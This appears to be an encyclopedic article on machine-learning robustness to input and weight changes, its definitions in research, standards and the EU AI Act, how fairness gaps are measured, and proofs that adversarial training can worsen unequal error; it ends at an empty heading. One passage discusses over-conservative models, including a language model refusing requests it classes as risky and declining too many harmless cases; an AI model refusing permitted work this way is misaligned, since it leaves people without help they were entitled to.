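# Robustness of machine-learning models to changed inputs and changed parameters, and its cost in fairness

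## What robustness means and when a model is over-conservative

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its performance when its inputs or parameters change in a specified way. A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns an answer, such as "will repay". Its parameters are the numbers set during this fitting, which is called training. Models are rarely used under the same conditions they were trained in, so engineers have methods that prepare a model for the worst change it could encounter, and sometimes for changes it will almost certainly never encounter. This preparation can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. Researchers disagree about who is affected, and in particular whether the loss falls on small or hard-to-classify groups of people.

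A bank trains a classifier on past loans in one region. The classifier multiplies each fact about an applicant (income, debts, years in the job) by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and approves everyone whose total passes a cut-off. The bank then opens branches in a second region, where applicants are younger and more of them do seasonal work, so the inputs change but the weights don't. A year later, the bank puts the classifier into a phone app, and its engineers round every weight from 32 bits to 8 to save memory. Someone whose total was just above the cut-off may now fall just below it, although nothing about that person has changed. A good result in the new region is no evidence that the phone version works, or the other way round, so calling the classifier "robust" means little without specifying which change it is robust to.

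### Robustness as a relation

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, build their definition on this point. They separate four things that a claim of robustness has to fix: a target, which must stay stable; a modifier, which changes; a domain, meaning the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance, meaning how much the target may move. Their formula reads:

for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

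T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain, d a measure of distance and α the tolerance. The expression do(M = m) comes from the theory of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to the value m, in fact or in thought. For the bank, T could be the share of applicants whom the classifier gets right, M the region, D a list of five regions and α three percentage points. If accuracy at home is 90%, the classifier passes when it reaches 87% in all five. (Taken literally, a rise to 95% would fail the test too, unless d counts only losses.)

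The target can be the model's accuracy, its individual predictions, or the explanations that accompany them. The tolerance depends on the stakes, so Freiesleben and Grote want a much smaller one for a clinical tool than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They see little sense in a universal domain, because every model's performance drops on some set of data.

Because the definition must hold "for all m", every case in the domain counts equally, however unlikely, and a single outlier is enough to break robustness. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far a result might be off. There, analysts weight each scenario by its probability, so a very rare disaster barely changes the estimate. They also treat robustness as relative to a starting point. A model that was poor from the start can be perfectly stable,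 so they consider the analysis worthwhile only for a model that already works under training conditions. Under their definition a model is either robust or not, whereas experimenters more often report how much performance dropped.

### Narrower definitions, the law and the standards

Much of the technical literature uses a narrower definition. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, restrict Freiesleben and Grote's account to stable predictive performance under changes in the input data. Under that definition, the bank's rounded weights do not raise a question of robustness. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers, instead define robustness as "the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters". Yet they divide the field into two main branches, deliberate attacks and natural disturbances, and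 describe both as alterations of the input, so their definition does not really fit the survey's subject matter. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reduce the matter to two questions, robustness of what and robustness to what, but they too limit the second to changes of input.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines robustness broadly in a technical report on neural networks, as an AI system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under any circumstances". A note includes hardware failure among these circumstances, and the report lists rounded ("quantized") weights among the settings an evaluator can test. No model could satisfy this definition if Freiesleben and Grote are right about universal domains. The testing procedure demands less, since it begins with a written statement of the robustness goals. In a draft of a further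 part, ISO (2025) keeps the broad definition but would require organizations to document the intended domain of use and to set, before the assessment, the largest drop in performance they will accept, so the test plan would specify the range and tolerance that the definition leaves out.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires "high-risk" systems, such as software for judging creditworthiness, to be robust. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* (European Commission) requires providers to make these systems "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act does not define robustness. They interpret paragraph 4 as covering accidental problems, under robustness,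 and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones, under cybersecurity. On that reading, a blurred scan of a payslip would be a robustness problem and a doctored payslip a security problem, though machine-learning researchers call both robustness problems.

Nolte and colleagues read the Act as letting providers balance its requirements against one another and accept some remaining risk, so "as resilient as possible" does not mean that resilience must come before everything else. They also conclude from an annex to the Act that providers should measure accuracy both overall and separately for the persons or groups on whom they intend to use the system. If making a system more robust lowered its accuracy for one group, the provider would thus have to record that loss.

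None of this binds the bank yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose deadline moved. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside products, partly so that companies can have the technical standards first. Those standards are still some time away. The 2021 report became a European document in December 2023, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), but it gives background on methods and sets no requirements. ISO still listed the newer part as a draft in June 2026, with voting closed. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's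 register, the European project on robustness itself began only on 4 August 2026.

### How inputs and parameters change

Here, x stands for the facts on an application, y for what the applicant later does, and P(x, y) for how often each combination occurs. A distribution shift is a difference in P between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the chance of each outcome given the input, stays the same. The bank's new region is an example if it has more 25-year-old seasonal workers than the home region but they are just as likely to repay. Under label shift, the frequency of the outcomes P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a clinic sees more influenza in winter, but influenza patients have the same symptoms as in summer. Under concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. For example,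 interest rates rise, and a household that would have repaid last year now defaults, although its income and debts are the same. Authors use these terms loosely. Freiesleben and Grote's example of label shift is COVID-19, where a dry cough and a loss of smell were less typical of the 2022 variants than of the disease in 2020. The symptoms of the illness changed, and not just its frequency, so on the usual definitions this is concept shift.

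Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of groups in a population but not the distribution within each group. If group g makes up a share π_g of the population and has distribution P_g, the population's distribution is the sum of the terms π_g · P_g, and only the π_g change. ISO's draft gives the example of a speech recognizer intended for a population that is half male and half female but turns out to be 80% male. Suppose the recognizer gets 95% of men's utterances right and 85% of women's. Its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, whereas it would have fallen to 87% if the population had turned out to be 80% female. Accuracy within each group is the same in both cases, so overall accuracy can rise after a shift without any improvement for the weaker group.

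The categories also overlap. If two groups hand in identical forms but repay at different rates, and the form does not record the group, then a change in the mix of groups changes P(y | x), which looks to the bank like concept shift.

Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. In an example from Freiesleben and Grote, a model that predicts the risk of loan default is fair across demographic groups at first. After a few months it assigns higher interest rates to marginalized groups, because more privileged applicants have learned to game it.

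All of these are changes in a population, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst change to each single input. An attacker replaces x with x + δ, choosing the δ that does the most damage while keeping its size within a limit ε. Tocchetti and colleagues list three common ways to measure that size: the L0 distance counts the entries of the input that differ, the L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single entry. Under an L∞ limit, an attacker can change every pixel of a photograph, but each by no more than ε. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention noise of this kind, invisible to people, that leads a model to label harmless moles as malignant tumors.

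A parameter perturbation is a change to the trained model's weights, from θ to θ + ν. It can come from rounding, random noise, a hardware fault or pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to 8 bits gives 256 levels about 0.0078 apart, so no weight moves by more than about 0.0039. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, and a weight can move by up to about 0.067. ISO warns in its draft that changing numerical precision at deployment can affect robustness, and recommends repeating the statistical tests afterwards.

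For a classifier as simple as the bank's, one can calculate how far each kind of change can move a person's total. If an attacker may alter every fact by up to ε, the total moves by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), where the w are the weights. This bound is the same for every applicant. If instead every weight moves by up to r, the total moves by at most r(|x₁| + … + |x_d|), which depends on the applicant's facts, x. If the bank expresses each fact as a distance from the average, this bound is larger for people with unusual files. With ten facts of size 1, rounding the weights to 8 bits can shift a total by up to 0.039 and rounding them to 4 bits by up to 0.67, although in practice the errors partly cancel. Deep networks, which chain many such sums with curved functions in between, have no formula this simple. Still, there is no general reason to expect that a model which withstands altered inputs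 will also withstand altered weights, or that the same people will be close to a changed decision in both cases.

### Four training objectives

To train a model, engineers choose a loss ℓ(θ; x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer for x gets further from the truth y, and look for the weights θ that make it small. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training records. It assumes, as Ben Braiek and Khomh stress, that training data and later data come independently from the same distribution. The other three objectives in the table each replace part of ERM's average with a worst case. P now stands for the training sample, with every record weighted equally, and E_P for the average over it.

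| Objective | What training minimizes over θ | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training (ERM) | E_P[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] | Average loss on the records as they are |
| Adversarial training | E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ] | Average loss after the worst small alteration of each record |
| Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) | max over Q in U of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] | Average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set U |
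| Training against weight changes | max over ‖ν‖ ≤ ρ of E_P[ ℓ(θ + ν; x, y) ] | Average loss after the worst small change to the weights |

Adversarial training takes the maximum inside the average, so each record gets its own worst-case alteration. Training against weight changes takes the maximum outside the average, because all records share one set of weights. It searches for the single weight change within a ball of radius ρ that most increases the average loss. A change that ruins the results for a small group and spares everyone else has little effect on that average, so the method may not make the model robust to it.

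DRO is the most general of the four. The set U, called the uncertainty set, may contain every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data. If U contains only the training distribution, DRO is standard training. If U contains every distribution that can result from moving each record by at most ε without changing its label, DRO is adversarial training.

Group DRO instead takes U to be all mixtures of some named groups. The average loss under a mixture cannot exceed the loss of its worst-off group, so the maximum over U is the worst group's loss, and the method minimizes that. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to a majority and 10% to a minority. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the majority and 0.5 on the minority, while model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. Standard training selects A because its average loss is 0.14, compared with 0.21 for B. Group DRO selects B, whose worst-group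 loss is 0.3 rather than 0.5.

For large networks, nobody can compute these inner maxima exactly, so engineers approximate them. Adversarial training usually does this by moving the input a few steps in the direction that increases the loss. The model is then trained against the alterations this search found, which may not be the worst ones.

### Three senses of "over-conservative"

Critics of robust training often call its products over-conservative, and the word covers at least three complaints.

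A model may be called over-conservative when it guards against implausible conditions. This can happen because a worst-case objective treats every case in its uncertainty set equally, however unlikely. Suppose one model misjudges 10% of a bank's applicants in ordinary months and 40% in a kind of crash that comes in one month out of a thousand, while another misjudges 20% in either. Over the long run, the first is wrong about 10% of the time and the second 20%. A worst-case method whose uncertainty set includes the crash still selects the second, which misjudges twice as many applicants in 999 months out of a thousand. The fault, if it is one, lies in the choice of the set. ISO advises in the draft that test noise should represent disturbances that can realistically occur. Tamponi and colleagues repeat a similar point from Freiesleben and Grote, that protection against attackers is vital for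 a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist's forecast. But the probabilities of rare events are often unknown, which was the reason for preparing for the worst case.

"Over-conservative" can also describe a model that falls back too often on the majority answer or on a "no". A classifier that rejects every application is perfectly stable if stability means unchanged output, as it does in ISO's draft, because no change to an applicant's form alters the decision. Adversarial training can produce such a classifier. Suppose 100 applicants each have a single score: −1 for the 60 who will default and +1 for the 40 who will repay. A cut-off at 0 sorts them without error as long as scores can change by less than 1. If scores can change by up to 2, a defaulter's score can match a repayer's, and the cut-off rule with the fewest worst-case errors rejects all 100 people, including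 the 40 who would have repaid. If repayers had been the larger group, the rule with the fewest worst-case errors would have approved everyone.

Some models can decline to answer. A lender's system can pass doubtful applications to a member of staff, and a language model can refuse a request that it classes as risky. Up to a point, this is a safety measure. Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend leaving uncertain predictions out of decisions, ISO counts a handover to a human operator as one way to achieve robustness, and Article 15 of the AI Act allows for backup and fail-safe plans. A model is over-conservative when it declines too many harmless cases, and how many is too many depends on what happens to those cases next. Waiting a day for a loan officer does an applicant little harm, but an application that nobody picks up has in effect been rejected.

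These faults can occur separately, so an experiment that finds one is not by itself evidence of the others. A model trained against absurd scenarios may still give a prediction for every input and favor neither outcome, and a model from standard training may reject nearly everyone because nearly everyone in its data defaulted.

Researchers disagree about whether the disadvantages of robustness, in whichever sense, fall mostly on minorities. The argument that they do is that a small group contributes little to an average loss, and its members more often have unusual files or lie close to the cut-off. A method that trades accuracy for safety would then lose accuracy mostly on them. The argument against is that the minority is often itself the worst case. In the group DRO example above, worst-case training lowered the minority's loss from 0.5 to 0.3 and raised the majority's. The surveys have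 not settled the matter. Tocchetti and colleagues treat trade-offs with fairness as a possible effect of robustness methods, Freiesleben and Grote cite an argument that robustness and fairness converge, and Nolte and colleagues say in a footnote that the discussion is ongoing.

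## How robustness and group disparity are measured

Part of this disagreement comes from differences in measurement. The same two models can look fair or unfair depending on which rates an evaluator compares and whether the inputs were altered first.

Suppose a lender tests three models on 1,000 past applicants, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. Half of each group is qualified, meaning they would repay. Model 1 comes from standard training and correctly judges 846 people in A and 80 in B. Model 2 comes from robust training and correctly judges 792 in A and 65 in B. Model 3 rejects everyone, so it correctly judges only the unqualified applicants, 450 in A and 50 in B.

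### Accuracy and approval rates

A group's accuracy, written acc_A or acc_B, is the share of its members that the model classifies correctly. Average accuracy is the mean of these shares weighted by group size, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. Accuracy disparity is the difference in accuracy between two groups. When there are more than two groups, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) uses the largest difference between any pair.

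Two other common measures compare the models' decisions instead of their correctness. The demographic-parity difference compares positive-prediction rates (PPR), here the share of each group that the model approves, qualified or not. The equal-opportunity difference compares true-positive rates (TPR), the share of qualified applicants whom the model approves. Computing these measures requires knowing which people the models got wrong. Suppose model 1 approves 423 of the 450 qualified people and 27 unqualified people in A, and 35 of the 50 qualified people and 5 unqualified people in B. Model 2 approves 396 qualified and 54 unqualified people in A, and 20 qualified and 5 unqualified people in B.

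| Measure | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 0.9 · acc_A + 0.1 · acc_B | 92.6% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | min(acc_A, acc_B) | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Accuracy disparity | acc_A − acc_B | 14 points | 23 points | 0 |
| Demographic-parity difference | PPR_A − PPR_B | 10 points | 25 points | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity difference | TPR_A − TPR_B | 24 points | 48 points | 0 |

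Model 2 makes 69 more mistakes than model 1, and 54 of them concern people in A. But accuracy falls by 6 percentage points for A and by 15 for B. Average accuracy falls by 6.9 points, which is close to the loss for A, the majority, so the average is a poor measure of the loss for B.

Robust accuracy at strength ε is the probability that the model's answer h(x + δ) equals y for every alteration δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here too, evaluators usually run an approximate search (an attack) instead of finding the exact worst case, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. They can compute robust accuracy separately for each group, then find the worst-group figure and the disparity as before. For a parameter perturbation, they change the weights and recompute the whole table.

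Some papers instead report an attack-success rate, which *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) defines as the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. This rate excludes people the model had already misjudged. If an attack on model 1 reduced the number of correct answers in group B from 80 to 60, its success rate there would be 20 out of 80, or 25%, but 40% of the group would now have a wrong answer.

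Rivas and Frank's main measure is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases. Average accuracy can be misleading. With model 3, for example, if only 10% of applicants were qualified, rejecting everyone would score 90% on average accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy.

### Levelling down

Model 3 is perfectly fair by the three differences in the table, but it rejects everyone, so it is useless to the lender and to qualified applicants. Its accuracy disparity is zero only because half of each group is qualified, while the other two differences would be zero in any population. Because it rejects everyone, it is also perfectly stable, and its robust accuracy is 50% at every strength.

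Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Model 3 is an extreme case, but Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that ordinary fairness methods do the same on a smaller scale. Model 1 approves 50% of A and 40% of B. If the lender cancels 90 approvals in A, both rates are 40% and the demographic-parity difference disappears, but B receives no additional loans. Cancer-screening software can likewise reach equal opportunity by missing tumors in one group that it would otherwise have caught. Rivas and Frank observed some levelling down in their experiment on income records, where most of the narrowing came from fewer positive predictions for men.

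Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that the field adopted strict equality by default, as a formula that was easy to optimize. They don't rule out that equality could sometimes justify a loss, but find that researchers don't collect or report the information needed to justify one. Besides the material loss, the harms they list include stigma, loss of solidarity, unequal concern and missed chances for real improvement. They propose instead minimum rate constraints, which set a minimum rate that every group must reach. If the lender required a true-positive rate of at least 80% in each group, model 1 would fail because its rate in B is 70%, and model 3 would fail in both groups. Cancelling loans in A would not help any model pass.

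Some egalitarians accept the unwelcome conclusion. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), the philosophers Cohen and Temkin defend equality, even when it requires levelling down, as the best description of what justice is before any compromise with other values. On that view, model 3's equality makes it better than model 1 in one respect, but the lender should still not use it because so many people lose by it.

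Another reply, suggested in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), is to require both equality and a minimum for each group, set at what the group would get with no fairness rule. This rules out levelling down, but it may also make full equality impossible. If A's true-positive rate must stay at 94% or more, B's must rise to at least 94% to match it, and the data may not contain enough information for that.

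*Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), which Mittelstadt and Russell also co-wrote, identifies a more serious limit to the objection. Suppose the lender has money for only 250 loans and can tell perfectly who is qualified. It gives 240 loans to A's 450 qualified applicants (53%) and 10 to B's 50 (20%). It can now help B only by taking loans from A, and the best split for the worse-off group is 225 and 25, which serves 50% of each group's qualified applicants. Goethals and colleagues prove more generally that when the number of positive decisions is fixed and each extra one reduces a group's harm, minimizing the worst-off group's harm leads to equal harm, because moving a loan to a worse-off group lowers the maximum harm. In this example, the 15 loans that A loses go to B. Levelling down would cut A's rate to 20% as well and leave 150 loans unmade. A drop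 in the majority's rate is therefore not enough to show that a method levels down, since that also depends on what the other group received.

### What equal approval rates leave open

Demographic parity and equal opportunity sound alike, and a model that improves on one can get worse on the other. Rivas and Frank derive the exact relation. Let b_A and b_B be the shares of each group that are qualified, and let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom the model approves. Everyone approved is either qualified or not, so for each group

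PPR = b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR

Subtract B's equation from A's, then add and subtract b_A · TPR_B and (1 − b_A) · FPR_B. The terms regroup into

PPR_A − PPR_B = b_A (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − b_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (b_A − b_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B)

The left side is the demographic-parity difference, and the first term on the right contains the equal-opportunity difference. For model 1 the false-positive rates are 6% and 10%, so the right side is 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × (−4) + 0, which equals the 10 points in the table. The last term is zero because the same share of each group is qualified. If 60% of A and 40% of B were qualified, a model that made no mistakes would have a demographic-parity difference of 20 points, all from the last term.

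The three terms can cancel when added. Suppose the lender equalizes approval rates at 50% by approving 10 more people in B, all of them unqualified. Qualified people in B are no better off, and the equal-opportunity difference is still 24 points, but the rise in B's false-positive rate from 10% to 30% offsets it in the total. If the lender had approved 10 more qualified people instead, the approval rates would have been the same, but the equal-opportunity difference would have fallen to 4 points.

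Rivas and Frank show that the cancellation can be complete for an equal-opportunity difference of any size. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and a model approves 40% of the qualified people and none of the unqualified in A, but 40% of the unqualified and none of the qualified in B. It therefore approves 20% of each group, which is 180 of 900 people in A and 20 of 100 in B. The demographic-parity difference is zero, while the equal-opportunity difference is 40 points. Changing the 40% to any other share changes the equal-opportunity difference to match, up to 100 points, and swapping the groups makes it negative.

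The sign of the difference also matters, because it shows which group is worse off. Suppose a fairness constraint lowers A's true-positive rate from 94% to 84% and raises B's from 70% to 90%. The equal-opportunity difference goes from +24 to −6 percentage points, and qualified people in A are now more likely to be turned away than those in B. Rivas and Frank measured such reversals when they tightened the parity constraint on their income data. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) defines both measures as absolute values, as is common, so the change in the example above would look like an improvement from 24 to 6.

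### Reading a trade-off from a curve

A single model gives one pair of numbers, such as 92.6% accuracy and a gap of 14 points. This doesn't reveal whether a smaller gap was available at the same accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues define the trade-off as a curve:

τ*(ψ) = the smallest gap of any model h in a class H, subject to acc(h) ≥ ψ

For every accuracy level ψ, the curve gives the best fairness that this type of model can reach on this kind of data. Engineers approximate it by adding a penalty λ · (gap) to the loss and retraining for many values of λ, or by adjusting the cut-offs of a finished model. A model lies off the curve if another model is at least as good in both accuracy and fairness and better in one of them. On unaltered inputs, model 2 is off the curve because model 1 is more accurate and has a smaller gap. This comparison omits the benefit of robust training, which would appear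 on a third axis, robust accuracy.

Models 1 and 3 also provide a baseline. If the lender threw away half of the applications at random and used model 1 for the rest, average accuracy would be 71.3% and the accuracy disparity would be 7 points. Any method that loses more than 21 points of accuracy to halve the disparity does worse than this baseline.

The curve's steepness depends on the data, so Taufiq and colleagues advise against a universal limit such as "no gap above 10%". They also warn against reading too much into small differences between curves. When they evaluated the same trained model on two different samples of test data from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, one curve looked clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 62% and 66%.

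Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two mistakes in comparisons between training methods. One is to compare a fairness method built on a strong model with a rival built on a weak one, and credit the method with the difference. The other is to require exact equality from one method but only approximate equality from another. To avoid both, they take any constrained model, choose new cut-offs for each group to maximize accuracy, and then adjust the cut-offs again to reach whatever level of disparity the comparison requires. They trained 11,000 models, most of them on US census data. Adjusting the cut-offs of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of disparity. They tested only tabular data, where standard methods probably come close to the best possible scores, so the result may not carry over to images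 or text.

The same caution applies to model 2. If a lower cut-off for group B would close most of its 48-point equal-opportunity difference while adding few false positives, the robust model still ranks B's applicants well and the cut-off is causing the difference. If no cut-off can do this, training has damaged the ranking.

### Too few people in the small group

The points on a curve are estimates, and those for the minority group are the least precise because the group is smaller. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n people is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80 correct answers out of 100, this gives 80% ± 7.8 points. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate in small samples and which the evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for accuracy, runs from 71.1% to 86.7%. For the 900 people in A, it runs only from 92.3% to 95.4%. The 14-point accuracy disparity of model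 1 could plausibly be anything from 6 to 22 points.

The equal-opportunity difference is harder still to estimate, because group B contributes only its 50 qualified people. Model 1's true-positive rate of 70% among them has a Wilson interval from 56% to 81%. Intervals can be even wider in real audits. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of a vendor's early-warning system, reports a true-positive rate of 0.667 for a test group of 42 people, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.88. One fairness correction raised the rate to 0.722. The published rates are consistent with 18 positive cases in that group, so the correction identified one more person.

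Model 2's measured gap is 9 points larger than model 1's. Because both models judged the same applicants, whether this difference is real depends on how far their mistakes overlap, which the totals don't show. Suppose that in A, model 2 gets 54 people wrong whom model 1 got right and corrects none of model 1's mistakes. If in B it newly misjudges 15 people and corrects none, the interval for the widening is about 2 to 16 points. If in B it newly misjudges 35 and corrects 20, the totals are the same but the interval is about −5 to 23 points. If an evaluator publishes only group accuracies, readers can't tell which interval applies.

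Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, criticize the widespread practice of flagging any gap above a fixed threshold, because it treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They use a large-sample interval when every relevant count is at least 30 and a Bayesian one otherwise. For model 1's approval rates of 50% and 40%, the large-sample interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 20.1 points. This barely includes zero, so the test does not detect a disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of the population, the test cannot find discrimination against a group with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them are rejected.

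*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) converts the interval into a score called the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Model 1 would score 6 points for its accuracy disparity and zero for its approval rates. Because intervals widen as groups shrink, a score of zero for a small group may reflect only a lack of data, and a lender that tests on few minority applicants can easily score zero.

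Sampling noise can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups, and each group's accuracy is measured on 100 people, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 74% on average, and the gap between the highest and lowest about 12 points. Measured worst-group accuracy is therefore too low on average, and the error grows with the number of groups.

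### Attack strength, tuning and the choice of groups

Suppose the lender now attacks models 1 and 2 at two strengths and finds these invented accuracies:

| Strength ε | Model 1: A, B | Gap | Model 2: A, B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no alteration) | 94%, 80% | 14 | 88%, 65% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 88%, 58% | 30 | 86%, 62% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 12%, 6% | 6 | 70%, 40% | 30 |

Robust training widens the gap on unaltered applications, narrows it at attack strength 0.1 and widens it again at 0.5, where model 1 has a small gap because it is wrong about nearly everyone. By worst-group accuracy, model 2 is worse than model 1 at 0 and better at both attack strengths. A paper that reports only one strength and one measure can therefore show robust training either helping or harming fairness, depending on which ones it reports. In Rivas and Frank's experiment, for instance, the approval gap of the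 models from standard training was about 5 points larger under the strongest attack than under no attack.

An attack's stated strength may also differ from its actual strength. An attack that starts at the original input and takes ten steps of 0.01 can change each entry by at most 0.10. Rivas and Frank point out that their training attack worked this way, although its nominal limit was 0.3.

Engineers choose a model's settings, such as how fast it learns and how long it trains, before running any of these tests. Cruz and Hardt note that varying these settings alone can produce a wide range of fairness values from the same algorithm. Engineers usually keep the settings with the best average accuracy. If group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%, a 1-point gain in A outweighs any loss in B of less than 9 points. For example, they would choose settings with accuracies of 95% in A and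 70% in B (92.5% on average) over settings with 92% and 84% (91.2% on average), even though the gap between the groups is 25 points instead of 8. A researcher who tunes the standard model for average accuracy and the robust model for accuracy in its worst group will credit robust training with an improvement that came from tuning.

A gap also depends on what counts as a group. Many studies of adversarial training compare accuracy between output classes, such as pictures of cats and pictures of trucks, and call a difference unfair. Cresswell's review defines accuracy disparity for groups such as age bands, but its evidence that adversarial training harms fairness consists of larger differences between classes. Rivas and Frank distinguish classes from groups, and the lender's models show why this matters. The classes here are "qualified" and "not qualified". Model 1 is right about 91.6% of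 qualified applicants and 93.6% of the others, a class gap of 2 points, while its accuracy disparity between A and B is 14 points. Model 3 is wrong about every qualified applicant and right about all the others, so its class gap is 100 points, but its accuracy disparity between A and B is zero.

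## Proofs about adversarial training and unequal error

Most theorems on this subject compare error rates between classes, such as applicants who will repay and applicants who will default, and apply to groups of people only indirectly. Theorists have proved that the best possible robust classifier can have more unequal error rates across classes than the best possible standard classifier, even with unlimited data and computing power.

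### Two clusters and a straight boundary

The usual model has two classes, each forming a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster around its own center. The classifier is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted total with a cut-off, as the bank's does, and so divides the space of cases with a straight boundary.

Theorists like this model because they can solve it exactly. A weighted sum of Gaussian features is Gaussian, so every error rate has the form Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, Φ(−2) is 2.3% and Φ(0) is 50%. The effect of the worst attack also has a simple formula, as it did for the bank's classifier.

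Limiting the proofs to linear classifiers loses less generality than one might expect. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) study two clusters of equal spread under attacks limited by straight-line (L2) distance. They prove that for any classifier, some linear one does at least as well on both unaltered and attacked inputs. In that setting, a trade-off that applies to all linear classifiers also applies to deep networks. If the clusters differ in spread, the best boundary is curved, and a theorem about linear classifiers describes only the best straight one.

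The model also leaves out the difficulty of learning from limited data, because the proofs assume that the engineer knows both clusters exactly. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) shows that even without an attacker, when there are many features and a very small minority, ordinary training misclassifies almost the entire minority over a range of signal strengths. Requiring a wider safety margin on the minority's side would bring both error rates close to zero.

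### Equal sizes, unequal spread

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) consider two classes of equal size, one more spread out than the other. A version with a single feature shows the mechanism.

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score. Half will default, and their scores center on −3 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half will repay, and their scores center on +3 with a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.78, where the density curves of the two groups cross. At that cut-off, the bank wrongly rejects 3.0% of the repayers and wrongly approves 1.3% of the defaulters.

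If an attacker can change scores by up to 2, a repayer with score s is certain to be judged correctly only if s − 2 is still above the cut-off. The worst alteration therefore makes the bank misjudge the same share of repayers as it would with no attacker if their scores centered on +1 instead of +3. Likewise, the defaulters' center moves from −3 to −1. The cut-off that minimizes the robust error on the real clusters is therefore +0.24, the same one that minimizes the ordinary error when each cluster is moved 2 points inward.

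The applicants' real scores haven't changed. On those scores, the new cut-off rejects 8.4% of the repayers and approves only 0.06% of the defaulters, so accuracy has fallen for the spread-out class (the repayers) and risen for the compact class (the defaulters).

The cut-off rises because it has to lie closer to the compact cluster than to the wide one. If it lay equally many standard deviations from both centers, it would be a third of the way from the defaulters' center to the repayers'. That point is −1 for the real centers and −0.33 for the shifted ones. (The repayers' curve is also lower because it is wider, which pushes both cut-offs up a little further.)

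Xu and colleagues prove this for any number of equally informative features. With d features centered on ±η, and spreads of σ and Kσ, the best cut-off for the total is

c(η) = K √(4d²η² / (K² − 1)² + q·d·σ²) − dη (K² + 1) / (K² − 1), where q = 2 log K / (K² − 1)

Robust training replaces η with η − ε. Since the cut-off c falls as η grows, this raises c for any K and any ε smaller than η.

Robust training makes the repayers less protected against alterations, in addition to lowering their accuracy. Under the worst alteration, replacing the standard cut-off with the robust one raises the share of repayers misjudged from 19% to 35% and lowers the share of defaulters misjudged from 41% to 11%. Robust training achieves its goal of reducing the average error, which falls from 30% to 23%, but all of the benefit goes to the defaulters, the compact class.

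In practice, adversarial training usually raises the error of every class, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiments on photographs. They account for this by adding many weak features, each of which an attacker can reverse. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, so both classes lose accuracy, and the spread-out class loses more. Their proof that it loses more compares distances in standard deviations rather than error rates, so it doesn't quite show that the error rises more. The conclusion does hold if the weak features together carry so much information that the standard classifier makes almost no mistakes.

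### Equal spread, unequal sizes

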